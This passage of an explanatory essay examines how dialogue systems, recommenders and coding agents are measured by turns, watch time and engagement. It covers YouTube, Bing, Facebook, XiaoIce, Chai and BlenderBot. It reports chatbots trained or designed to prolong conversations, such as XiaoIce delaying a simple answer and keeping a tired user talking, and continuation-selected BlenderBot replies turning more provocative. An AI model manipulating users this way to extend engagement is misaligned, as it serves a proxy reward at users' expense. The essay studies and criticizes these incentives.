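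Another difficulty is that the user's goal may form during the conversation. PARADISE compares the outcome with a key written beforehand, which works when the user already knows they want an evening train to Milano. Someone planning a vacation may not know whether they want the coast or the mountains until they have heard some prices. The turns in which they find out are needed or chosen, but a per-turn penalty counts them the same as repair. Even with a fixed goal, some solutions are better than others. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that their success measure does not score an express train higher than a local one, although finding the better train may take a longer conversation.

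Users who give up early also make a system look efficient. Hajdinjak and Mihelič counted the moves a user needed to "either fulfil or abandon" a request, so a caller who quit after one move scored as well as one who got the forecast in one. They counted abandoned requests separately. Without that count, shorter conversations could look like progress even if the system was driving frustrated callers away.

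Leaving failures out of the average creates a different distortion. *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (2017) reports the average length of successful conversations, which tends to fall during training. It also reports the success rate, which is essential because the average can also fall when a system gets worse. For example, a system that completes ten easy tasks in 5 turns each and ten hard ones in 15 turns each averages 10 turns. If it then starts failing at all the hard tasks, the average length of its successful conversations drops to 5, and it looks twice as fast.

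### When an agent works for an hour between messages

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn for coding agents as the activity between one human input and the next, and uses whole sessions to study productivity. By this definition, an agent can spend an hour reading files, writing code and running tests in a single turn. The number of turns therefore depends on what counts as input. Coding agents often ask permission before running a command, and if clicking to approve it ends a turn, a user who switches to automatic approval will have fewer turns for the same work.

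Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Turn duration is ambiguous in the same way as turn count. A more ambitious task lengthens a turn and a faster model shortens it, but neither change alone shows whether the user got what they wanted.

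The old per-turn penalty makes little sense at this scale. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of having misunderstood a request, and one more message would correct the mistake after the work is done. Asking first adds one turn and saves 0.1 turns on average, so a system penalized for each turn should guess. But a wrong guess can waste an hour. If the user minds that as much as 30 extra turns, asking adds one turn and saves the equivalent of 3 on average. A sensible measure would count the user's attention and the delay separately, since answering a question takes a few seconds of attention while waiting an hour may take none.

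Agents also stop for different reasons than a system handling a timetable call. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 completed turns and found that 35% of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 12% to ask for missing credentials or access. Many of these turns are necessary, and choosing between approaches is often part of working out the goal. When people interrupted the agent, they most often did so to supply missing context or corrections (32%), which is closer to repair. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

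More interruptions don't necessarily mean a worse agent. New users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also let it run without approval more often. Anthropic suggests experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. They may also be attempting harder tasks.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions would be much harder to interpret alone, because people also intervene less when they stop paying attention. Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded, so the doubling is less certain than the count of interventions.

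Some evaluations of agents avoid the question of turns by removing the user. Anthropic contrasts its figures with those of METR, which tests AI systems on tasks without human interaction and reports how long the tasks would take a person. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent ran or how often it would have needed help. Since no user is there to answer, an agent gains nothing in such a test by asking a good question.

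## More time as better: what watch time and search taught

A recommender system chooses which existing items, such as videos or posts, to show each person. The companies that run these systems usually count extra use as a gain, whereas the builders of telephone systems counted it as a drawback. YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and Pinterest have each optimized measures of engagement, and some of those measures failed in ways relevant to AI assistants. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, is an intermediate case because people search to find something and leave, but the company earns more when they search more.

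### From clicks to minutes

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favored videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In a later account, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match and instead opens one video after another of fans talking about it. Each of those videos gained a view, even though none was what the fan wanted. YouTube therefore switched to watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching, for suggested videos in March 2012 and announced the same change for search that October.

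When YouTube told video creators why it had switched to watch time, it argued that viewers who watch more are happier with what they have found, and that more viewing would bring in more revenue. The first claim could be wrong, but more viewing would bring in more revenue even if viewers weren't happier, so YouTube had a reason to keep the measure either way.

Views dropped by 20% as soon as watch time came in. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reports that the average time per video rose that same year, from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. The average would rise if many of the lost views came from people who opened a video and quickly closed it.

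*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes two neural networks that YouTube used to recommend videos, one to pick candidates and another to rank them. The ranking network estimates how many minutes a viewer will watch if shown a given video. It uses a slightly modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

Suppose YouTube shows a video N times and viewers click on it k times. Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, k/(N − k). YouTube instead weighted each click by the minutes watched afterwards, T, and gave each showing without a click a weight of 1. The model then learns

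odds = (T₁ + … + T_k) / (N − k) = (total minutes / N) × 1 / (1 − k/N)

The first factor is the average number of minutes watched per showing, which is what YouTube wants to know. The second is close to 1 if clicks are rare. With 1,000 showings and 20 clicks of five minutes each, the odds are 100/980, or about 0.102, and the true average is 0.1. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* checks the approximation on simulated data. When one showing in a thousand leads to a click, the estimate is almost exact. When half of the showings do, the estimate is 12.6, twice the true value of 6.3.

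An invented example shows what changes when a site ranks by expected minutes instead of clicks.

| Video | Clicks per 100 showings | Minutes watched per click | Minutes per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Three-minute answer | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Thirty-minute ramble | 4 | 9 | 36 |

The video with the misleading thumbnail ranks first by clicks and last by minutes watched. But ranking by minutes also puts the rambling video above the three-minute answer, although viewers watch all of the answer and less than a third of the ramble. A viewing can't last longer than the video itself, so ranking by minutes favors long videos even when a short one serves the viewer better.

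Some creators noticed this early and made their videos longer. Others made them shorter, hoping that a larger share of viewers would reach the end. YouTube advised against both, saying that it was optimizing for a video's contribution to the whole viewing session and that long videos often lose their audience. Optimizing for the session weakens the bias, since a dull half-hour video may end the session, but a video that holds people for nine minutes still has an advantage over one that answers their question in three.

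Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, denies that the site now pushes long videos. In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, he said that people increasingly watch on televisions and want longer videos there, and that YouTube recommends them for that reason. His explanation is plausible, but he gave no figures, and nobody outside the company can separate what viewers want from what the ranking has encouraged.

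### Time without satisfaction

Watch time also counts minutes that viewers later regret. In YouTube's account, an employee admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Beaupré describes a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes, so a video can gain minutes by withholding information.

According to Fortune (2019), YouTube responded by changing its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it gauges with surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and only videos rated four or five count toward what YouTube calls valued watch time. Few viewings come with a rating, so YouTube trained a model to predict how each viewer would have answered. It tests the model by comparing its predictions with some real answers kept out of the training data.

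YouTube kept engagement as a goal when it added satisfaction. KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) summarizes a ranking model that predicts engagement and satisfaction separately and combines the predictions in a weighted sum. Someone still has to decide how many minutes of watching count as much as one star in a rating. Beaupré says the weights differ between people and devices, since a like may mean more on a phone, where pressing the button is easy, than on a television.

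High ratings don't guarantee that a video benefits the viewer either. YouTube notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and it uses separate human assessments of accuracy to demote such videos. But quality and watch time don't always conflict. When the company demoted tabloid-style content, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

### The Bing bug

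A bug in one of Bing's A/B tests gave users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. (Repeats of the same query within half an hour count as one distinct query.) Microsoft's executives had set query share (Bing's share of all searches) and revenue per search as long-term goals. Judged by short-term versions of those goals, the bug was a large improvement.

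People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, which increased the number of queries. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads had become more relevant compared with the ordinary results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and makes more money until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

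queries / month = (users / month) × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that factor can't show which version is better. Of the two remaining factors, Kohavi and colleagues want sessions per user to rise, because satisfied people come back more often, and queries per session to fall, because people who find the answer quickly need fewer searches.

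Multiplying the two factors hides the conflict between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in the control group have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total, while people with the bug have 9.6 sessions with 2.3 queries each, or about 22. Queries per user are about 10% higher with the bug, although people return less often and work harder each time.

Typing another query is therefore a bad sign if it continues a session and a good sign if it starts one. Bing uses the usual thirty-minute cutoff between sessions, so someone who gives up on a search and tries again 25 minutes later makes the engine look worse. If they wait 35 minutes, the retry counts as a new session and makes the engine look better. This may not matter much when averaged over many users, but it would matter if a change led people to postpone their retries.

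Fewer queries per session can also mean that people gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend minimizing queries only if users complete their task. This resembles the reward of 20 points for success minus one per turn, except that a search engine usually can't measure success. They'd also rather count queries per task than per session, but tasks are hard to identify in a log.

Sessions per user is a better measure than total queries, but it also has weaknesses. It relies on the assumption that people return because they are satisfied. That's reasonable for a search engine when people can easily switch to a strong competitor, but less so for a product that people find hard to leave. Because the test fixes the number of users, it also can't measure how many people a worse engine would eventually drive to a competitor.

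### Facebook's meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook moved away from time spent as a goal. Fortune (2018) reports that Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of the company's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The company cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people.

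Facebook also wanted the new measure to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares. Internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that all three had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, conceded in remarks quoted by Inverse that the company was still working out how to measure what is meaningful.

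Facebook settled on a point system in which a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or message 30. It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that multiplication, 100 significant comments would earn as many points as 3,000 likes, even if the people commenting were quarreling.

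In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

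An often-quoted cut of 50 million hours a day in time spent on Facebook came before this change, so it isn't evidence about it. Facebook (2018) told investors that the cut resulted from steps taken in the last quarter of 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos. BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* puts the cut at about 5% of total time, which is about two minutes a day for each of the site's 1.4 billion daily users.

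People writing posts adapted to the new ranking. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. The head of BuzzFeed complained that divisive articles spread while its pieces on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Both had an interest in blaming the algorithm, and neither claim comes from an experiment. But Facebook's researchers reached a similar conclusion from their own data, finding that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

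The company could have reduced the effect. Part of the ranking algorithm boosted posts that it predicted people further down a chain of reshares would comment on or share. Early tests showed that weakening this part for posts about health and civic matters reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but didn't want to launch it if it substantially reduced meaningful interaction, the same proxy whose effects the change was meant to correct.

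### What Twitter users wanted to see

Facebook's surveys were internal, and the documents don't give the size of the decline. An outside audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), provides numbers. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and hid them during collection. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

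Comparing with recent tweets from the same accounts matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone sees angry tweets because they follow angry people, the algorithm isn't the cause. The table shows the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
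| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed does. Yet users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues take this as evidence that the algorithm follows users' behavior rather than their stated preferences. Readers did report slightly more happiness with the algorithm, though (+0.12).

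The gap of 0.18 is modest, and the participants were younger than typical Twitter users, more often Democrats, and willing to install a browser extension. The audit was also a single snapshot. If the algorithm had already led authors to write angrier tweets or users to follow angrier accounts, the chronological feed would contain some of the same anger, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's effect.

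Optimizing for what people say they want has problems too. The researchers simulated a feed for each participant from the ten tweets the person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but they were less partisan almost entirely because they dropped tweets from the other side. The share of tweets hostile to that side stayed about the same. An assistant trained only on what its users say they like might similarly learn to agree with them. However, the simulation had very few tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a feed with more civil political tweets available might not have this problem.

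### Which actions predict a return

The most detailed recent attempt to find better engagement signals comes from Pinterest, an app for browsing and saving images. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for actions within a session that predict whether someone will later use the app more. Return visits are rare and come too late to train on easily, so the researchers wanted an earlier substitute, which they call a downstream reward.

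They took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and tried to predict which of them would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% were. Given two random people, one who became more active and one who didn't, a model trained on one day's behavior could rank the first higher 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That's enough to screen possible signals but not to predict what any one person will do.

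Several signals changed sign when the researchers accounted for how many images a person had seen. The first column below compares a person's activity with their own history. The second compares their actions per image shown with their own recent rate.

| Signal | Relative to own history | Per image shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on images | + | − |
| Light interaction with many topics | + | − |
| Use of many parts of the app | + | − |
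| Saving images | + | + |
| Exploring from one image to related ones | + | + |
| Deep interaction with several topics | + | + |

A sign can flip depending on whether we look at the number of clicks or the click rate. Suppose someone usually sees 20 images and clicks on 4, but one day scrolls past 200 and clicks on 20. Five times as many clicks could mean growing interest, but their click rate has fallen from 20% to 10%, which suggests that they are scrolling without finding much they like.

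People also came back sooner after longer sessions. Wang and colleagues compared sessions above and below nine cutoffs between 2 and 38 minutes, and this held at every cutoff. At 20 minutes, the median difference in return time was about 2.7 hours. They propose that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to faster returns, which lead to retention, but they describe the evidence as "observational rather than causal".

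The caution is justified. The sample is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference, but longer sessions and earlier returns could still have a common cause. Someone planning a kitchen, for example, will browse longer tonight and come back sooner tomorrow because the kitchen isn't finished. Keeping that person in the app for another ten minutes wouldn't necessarily bring them back any earlier. Even with a randomized test, it would be hard to isolate the effect of session length, because most ways of lengthening a session also change what people see in it.

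In Pinterest's A/B tests, a ranking that rewarded recommendations leading to downloads and screenshots later in the session raised the number of successful sessions by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. The tests show that the new ranking as a whole caused these increases, but they don't establish the proposed chain. The standard for a successful session is also low, since enlarging one image or running one search is enough.

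Another reward penalized recommendations that people enlarged for less than a second and then abandoned. The first version improved overall results on the home page, but infrequent users began to return less. Wang and colleagues found that for these users, the time separating a fruitless glance from a useful one was closer to half a second. When each group had its own threshold, activity trends were positive for both. A developer who had looked only at the average, or stopped measuring early, would have kept the first version.

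None of this measures whether people benefited. Pinterest found early forms of engagement that predict later engagement, and fewer people hid or reported images under the final version of the penalty, which is mildly encouraging. But if some people return out of a habit they'd rather break, as models of users with conflicting preferences allow, a better predictor of return will also predict those habitual visits.

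### What carries over to assistants

Bing's decomposition applies best to assistants when the user has a task to finish. Turns per user equal sessions per user times turns per session, so an assistant that gives worse answers could raise the total because users need more turns to correct them, as the bug raised queries. A developer should at least look at the two factors separately. Bing's preferred directions don't suit every use, though. Users may want the extra turns in a session, and more sessions per user aren't always a good sign, because someone who has learned to write a spreadsheet formula may not need to come back.

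YouTube's and Facebook's experience applies more to open-ended conversation. Each company replaced a crude measure with one that seemed closer to what people valued, which fixed some problems and created others. So an assistant's developers shouldn't assume they will avoid new problems by rewarding, say, long thoughtful user messages instead of raw turn counts. Surveys, which weren't part of Facebook's point system, first revealed the problem there. A measure of benefit is most useful as a check if nobody is optimizing for it.

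Trouble will probably come faster with assistants. A recommender can only choose among items that exist, so YouTube's ranking couldn't favor drawn-out videos until people had made them. An assistant writes each reply itself, so a training run that rewards length can produce padding or induced turns directly, without anyone having to notice the incentive. The assistant can also tailor them to what a person has just written, whereas a recommender personalizes the selection of videos but not the videos themselves.

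That difference also makes surveys less useful for assistants. Thousands of viewers may rate the same video, so YouTube can estimate its quality from actual ratings. Few people see the same reply from an assistant, so a model that predicts ratings has to extrapolate to text that nobody has rated. Meta had this problem with its chatbots when training produced replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

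YouTube's shortcut for predicting watch time would fail in a chat. It works because users don't click on most of the videos they are shown, but in a long conversation they answer most of the replies. In a conversation of fifteen turns, the user answers fourteen of the fifteen replies, and at that rate the formula would overstate the expected value by a factor of fifteen.

One advantage assistants have over recommenders is that users often write why they are continuing. A video site's developers can't tell from nine minutes of viewing whether someone was interested or impatient without asking. When a user complains to an assistant that a formula still fails on blank cells, the developer has little doubt about why they continued and doesn't need a survey. Users who leave without writing anything are still as hard to interpret as YouTube viewers who give no feedback.

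## Rewarding chatbots for keeping the conversation going

Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014 to keep people company. Its developers counted each additional turn as a success. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018) measured the success of social chatbots by the average number of turns per session. They expected a web search to take one turn, a personal assistant one to three, a task like planning a trip three to seven, and a social chatbot ten or more.

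A companion chatbot has no task to complete, such as a booking, so its developers can't measure a success rate. Shum and colleagues didn't think the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, measured emotional engagement. They reasoned that people talk to a social chatbot because they need affection and a sense of belonging, so a chatbot that meets those needs will have long conversations. This makes sense if users take most of the extra turns because they want to, as they may well do when they open the app just to chat.

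XiaoIce seems to induce some of its turns, though. In an example Shum and colleagues present as good design, a user asks what time it is. XiaoIce has the answer but first replies with something related, gives the time only at the end, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip. They say the delay helps XiaoIce understand the user better and makes the conversation more interesting. But someone who only wanted to know the time needs extra turns to get it, and the measure counts those turns in XiaoIce's favor.

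### Averaging over months

XiaoIce's developers knew that a chatbot could increase its turns per session with replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which make the user explain. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that such tricks fail in the long run because few people return to a chatbot that bores them. They therefore averaged turns per session over one to six months and millions of users, and also tracked the number of active users. For the same reason, they added skills such as reporting the weather, which shorten conversations at first but might make people trust XiaoIce and come back.

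Averaging session length over a long period protects against tricks that annoy people, but not against tricks they tolerate, such as delaying an answer, or tricks that work by creating a habit. The average also rises if people with short sessions quit, and that loss shows up only in the number of active users.

XiaoIce's average conversation grew from 5 turns in May 2014 to 19 in August 2015 and 23 in August 2016. The average then stayed at 23 for two years while the number of active users grew from 150 million to 660 million. Zhou and colleagues note that 23 turns is well above the average of 9 they found in conversations between people. They present this as an achievement, but longer conversations don't necessarily make a chatbot better company than a person.

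Part of the increase came from a component that detects signs of boredom, such as "OK" or "I see", and proposes a new topic. In a one-month A/B test, it added 0.5 turns to the average conversation. In Zhou and colleagues' example, XiaoIce brings up a song after the user calls the conversation boring and mentions going to bed.

Zhou and colleagues report that an empathy module had no significant effect on turns per session, but that active users on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. The increase is presumably a before-and-after figure, not an A/B comparison, so other causes may have contributed. Still, they called the module the most important feature of that year's version, so they weren't judging features by turns alone.

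Another of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell turns the user chose from turns the chatbot induced. A user waiting for a late train writes that she is exhausted and says good night. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet, and they talk for more than thirty turns about loneliness and the kind of boyfriend she wants. Zhou and colleagues believe the conversation helped her regain her confidence, and she tells XiaoIce she is glad it's there, but she may also have stayed up later than she meant to.

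XiaoIce's longest recorded conversation lasted 7,151 turns and more than 29 hours. Shum and colleagues took such sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives. Zhou and colleagues report the same record, but they also warn that people might become addicted and describe a 30-minute limit on sessions to protect users' health. The limit makes extreme sessions less likely, but XiaoIce's developers still had a reason to lengthen shorter ones.

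### Dividing a conversation's length among its replies

Zhou and colleagues described turns per session as a reward to maximize, but they pursued it mostly by trial and error, adding features and watching how users responded. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used conversation length directly in reinforcement learning. To do this, they had to turn one number for the whole conversation into a reward for each reply. In a conversation of N turns, the reward for reply n is

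reward(n) = N × γ^(N − n), for n < N

where γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With N = 10 and γ = 0.9, reply 1 gets 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9. Reply 5 gets about 5.9, and reply 9 gets 10 × 0.9 = 9. The replies shortly before the user leaves therefore earn the most.

The formula doesn't always give a higher reward for a longer conversation. With γ = 0.9, the opening reply earns 3.3 in a conversation of five turns, 3.9 in one of ten and 2.7 in one of twenty, because the discount eventually outweighs the growth in N. Jaques and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.5 among their training settings. If they used the same value here, the opening reply earned 1 in a two-turn conversation and about 0.02 in a ten-turn one. Their algorithm also credits a reply with part of the reward that later replies earn, but this only partly offsets the drop. So the experiment is a weak test of the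 effects of training a chatbot to prolong conversations.

Conversation length was one of seven signals in the bots' combined reward, and it had the smallest weight, 0.12. The bots also earned reward when users expressed positive feelings, became more positive over the conversation, laughed (the program counted each "ha") or wrote more words. The other two signals rewarded the bots for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to what the user had written. The new bots trained on 14,232 recorded exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots, and had no live conversations while they learned.

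Without further constraints, a bot trained this way asked a question every turn and made every reply as long as the program allowed. It also produced nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" Jaques and colleagues prevented this by penalizing the bot for straying from what the original language model would have written. With the penalty, the bots wrote more plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

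They then trained separate bots, each on one signal, and asked people to chat with them. Participants rated each bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a maximum total of 35.

| Signal used as the reward | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment from the user | 15.40 |
| Asking questions | 14.71 |
| Words in the user's replies | 13.70 |
| Change toward positive sentiment | 13.60 |
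| Conversation length | 13.57 |
| Users' upvotes and downvotes | 13.00 |
| Laughter from the user | 12.98 |
| Similarity to the user's message | 12.43 |

The margins of error are between 1.4 and 1.9 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance, including the one between sentiment and length. A year later, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reported that the original language model, before any reinforcement learning, scored 18.59, so training on any of the eight signals had apparently made the chatbot worse.

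A second set of experiments, which started from a simpler language model, had a similar result. That model scored 16.03, and the best bot trained on a combination of signals scored 12.18. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots had too little data and became repetitive by falling back on a narrow range of replies that had earned high rewards. A bot trained only to avoid repeating itself scored 15.48. The low ratings may therefore reflect the training method more than the choice of signals.

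By then they had dropped conversation length from the combined reward. They had checked about thirty candidate signals to see which were higher for upvoted replies, and length was not one of them. This is only weak evidence against length, because an upvoted reply and a downvoted one in the same conversation share the same length value and differ only in their position. But it does suggest that a conversation's length is a poor guide to which of its replies people liked.

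### Chai's continuation labels

Irvine and colleagues labeled each chatbot reply on the Chai app as good if the user wrote again, so they didn't have to divide a total for the whole conversation among its replies. They trained a reward model to predict this label from the most recent part of the conversation, and used it to pick the best of four draft replies.

The reward model had only 124 million parameters, compared with the chatbot's 6 billion, but when trained on 24 million labeled replies it made conversations about 50% longer than they were without a reward model. Using ten times as much training data added 11.4 percentage points to the gain, while making the reward model ten times as large added only 5.0. A company with many users could therefore easily keep improving such a system.

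The label makes some sense for Chai, where users seldom have a problem to solve, but in an assistant it can mark as bad the reply that solved the user's problem. Irvine and colleagues also tried labeling the last two, four or eight replies as bad, and labeling two lengthened conversations the most. If a user needed fifteen attempts to get a working spreadsheet formula, labeling the last two replies this way would mark the working formula and the last failed attempt as bad, and the thirteen earlier failures as good.

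The two methods can disagree about the same reply. In a ten-turn conversation, reply 9 gets the highest reward under Jaques and colleagues' formula, but Chai's two-reply version labels it bad. Both groups were trying to reward long conversations, but neither could tell which replies had made a conversation long.

Conversation length can depend on things other than a reply's content, such as its speed. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3.0% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter. Choosing each reply from sixteen drafts made conversations 13.6% longer than choosing from four, but it required more computation, so the researchers kept to four.

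### Thirty days on Chai

Chai users can also press a button to replace a reply they don't like. Irvine and colleagues used these retries as another label and compared three reward models over thirty days. One predicted whether the user would write again, one whether the user would accept the reply without a retry, and one whether both would happen. Each model was tested on a separate group of new users, and another group used a control version without a reward model. The table shows changes relative to the control.

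| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The continuation target lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. The no-retry target raised retention by twice as much, though it barely lengthened conversations. A developer who picked the version with the longest conversations would have given up more than half of the available gain in retention.

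The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points. If these are standard errors, the gap between the continuation and no-retry targets is about two standard errors, so it's probably real. The gap between the no-retry and combined targets could easily be due to chance.

The retry rate fell by about the same amount in all three groups, and slightly more with the continuation target, so getting fewer replies they disliked doesn't easily explain why people came back. Perhaps the no-retry model also learned to avoid replies that put people off without making them press the button. Or the continuation model may have favored replies that people felt they had to answer, such as questions, and people may have tired of this. Irvine and colleagues don't report how the selected replies differed, so their data don't show whether either explanation is right.

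The retention gains also grew over the thirty days, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days. A test lasting a day or two would have shown smaller gains, and most of Chai's tests tracked conversation length for only about twelve hours. A company that wants quick results is therefore likely to optimize conversation length even if it cares more about retention.

Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether any of this benefited users. Their closest measure was star ratings, which they requested for 5% of replies. Of these ratings, 84.3% were the maximum of four stars, which leaves little room to detect an improvement. They trained reward models on the ratings but judged the models by how much they lengthened conversations. The gains in retention don't prove that users benefited either, since people can also return out of habit.

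### What kind of reply gets an answer

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. They trained a separate classifier to predict each of several signals in the user's next message. They then had BlenderBot draft twenty replies and kept the one that a given classifier scored highest.

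Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. The preference column below shows how often the selected reply won minus how often it lost, in percentage points. The researchers used a language model to detect controversial, unfriendly or information-seeking replies, and its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time.

| Signal in the user's next message | Preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
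|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any reply at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

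The continuation label ("any reply at all") did worst. Crowdworkers liked the selected replies no better than the usual ones, and the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that these replies may provoke users into answering again. Selecting for replies likely to get joyful answers from users halved the share of controversial replies, and crowdworkers preferred the results.

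These percentages come from 200 replies per signal. The continuation label produced 49 controversial replies, compared with 34 from the usual BlenderBot, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The rise in unfriendly replies, from 18 to 25, could easily be chance. The joy signal reduced controversial replies from 34 to 17, which is firmer evidence that the choice of signal matters.

Another reason to expect trouble from the continuation label is that BlenderBot's usual replies already scored 0.957 out of 1 on that classifier, while the selected ones scored 0.999. When nearly every draft seems likely to get an answer, small differences decide which one is selected, and those may have more to do with provocation than quality. The usual replies scored only 0.332 on the classifier for answers of at least 20 words, so selection had much more room to raise the score.

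That classifier also produced the replies that crowdworkers liked most, even though 12.5% of those replies were unfriendly. A long answer takes effort, so it may be better evidence of interest than a short one, but Pang and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be a tirade. The crowdworkers read other people's conversations and judged one reply at a time, so they could tell whether a reply was sensible and friendly, but not whether a user would find twenty similar replies tiring.

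With nearly all the signals, the selected replies sought information more often than usual. Part of this increase was unrelated to engagement, because choosing the draft to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability raised the share of such replies to 43%. But the share reached 56% and 60% with two of the signals, which suggests that the classifiers also favored questions. Pang and colleagues found that some of these questions were off-topic and may have served mainly to keep the user talking.

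They had also tried to predict how many more messages a user would send after a given reply, but abandoned the idea because the best classifier was right only 58.7% of the time, not much better than guessing. This fits the weak relationship between length and ratings within a single Alexa Prize chatbot. If a reply gives so little information about how long the conversation will last, a system that rewards each reply for the total length is learning mostly from noise.

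Pang and colleagues never tested the selected replies on users, so their experiment doesn't show that provocation lengthens conversations. Irvine and colleagues showed that a continuation label can lengthen conversations, but didn't examine the replies for provocation. Establishing that people stayed because the chatbot provoked them would require a single experiment that measured both provocation and conversation length.

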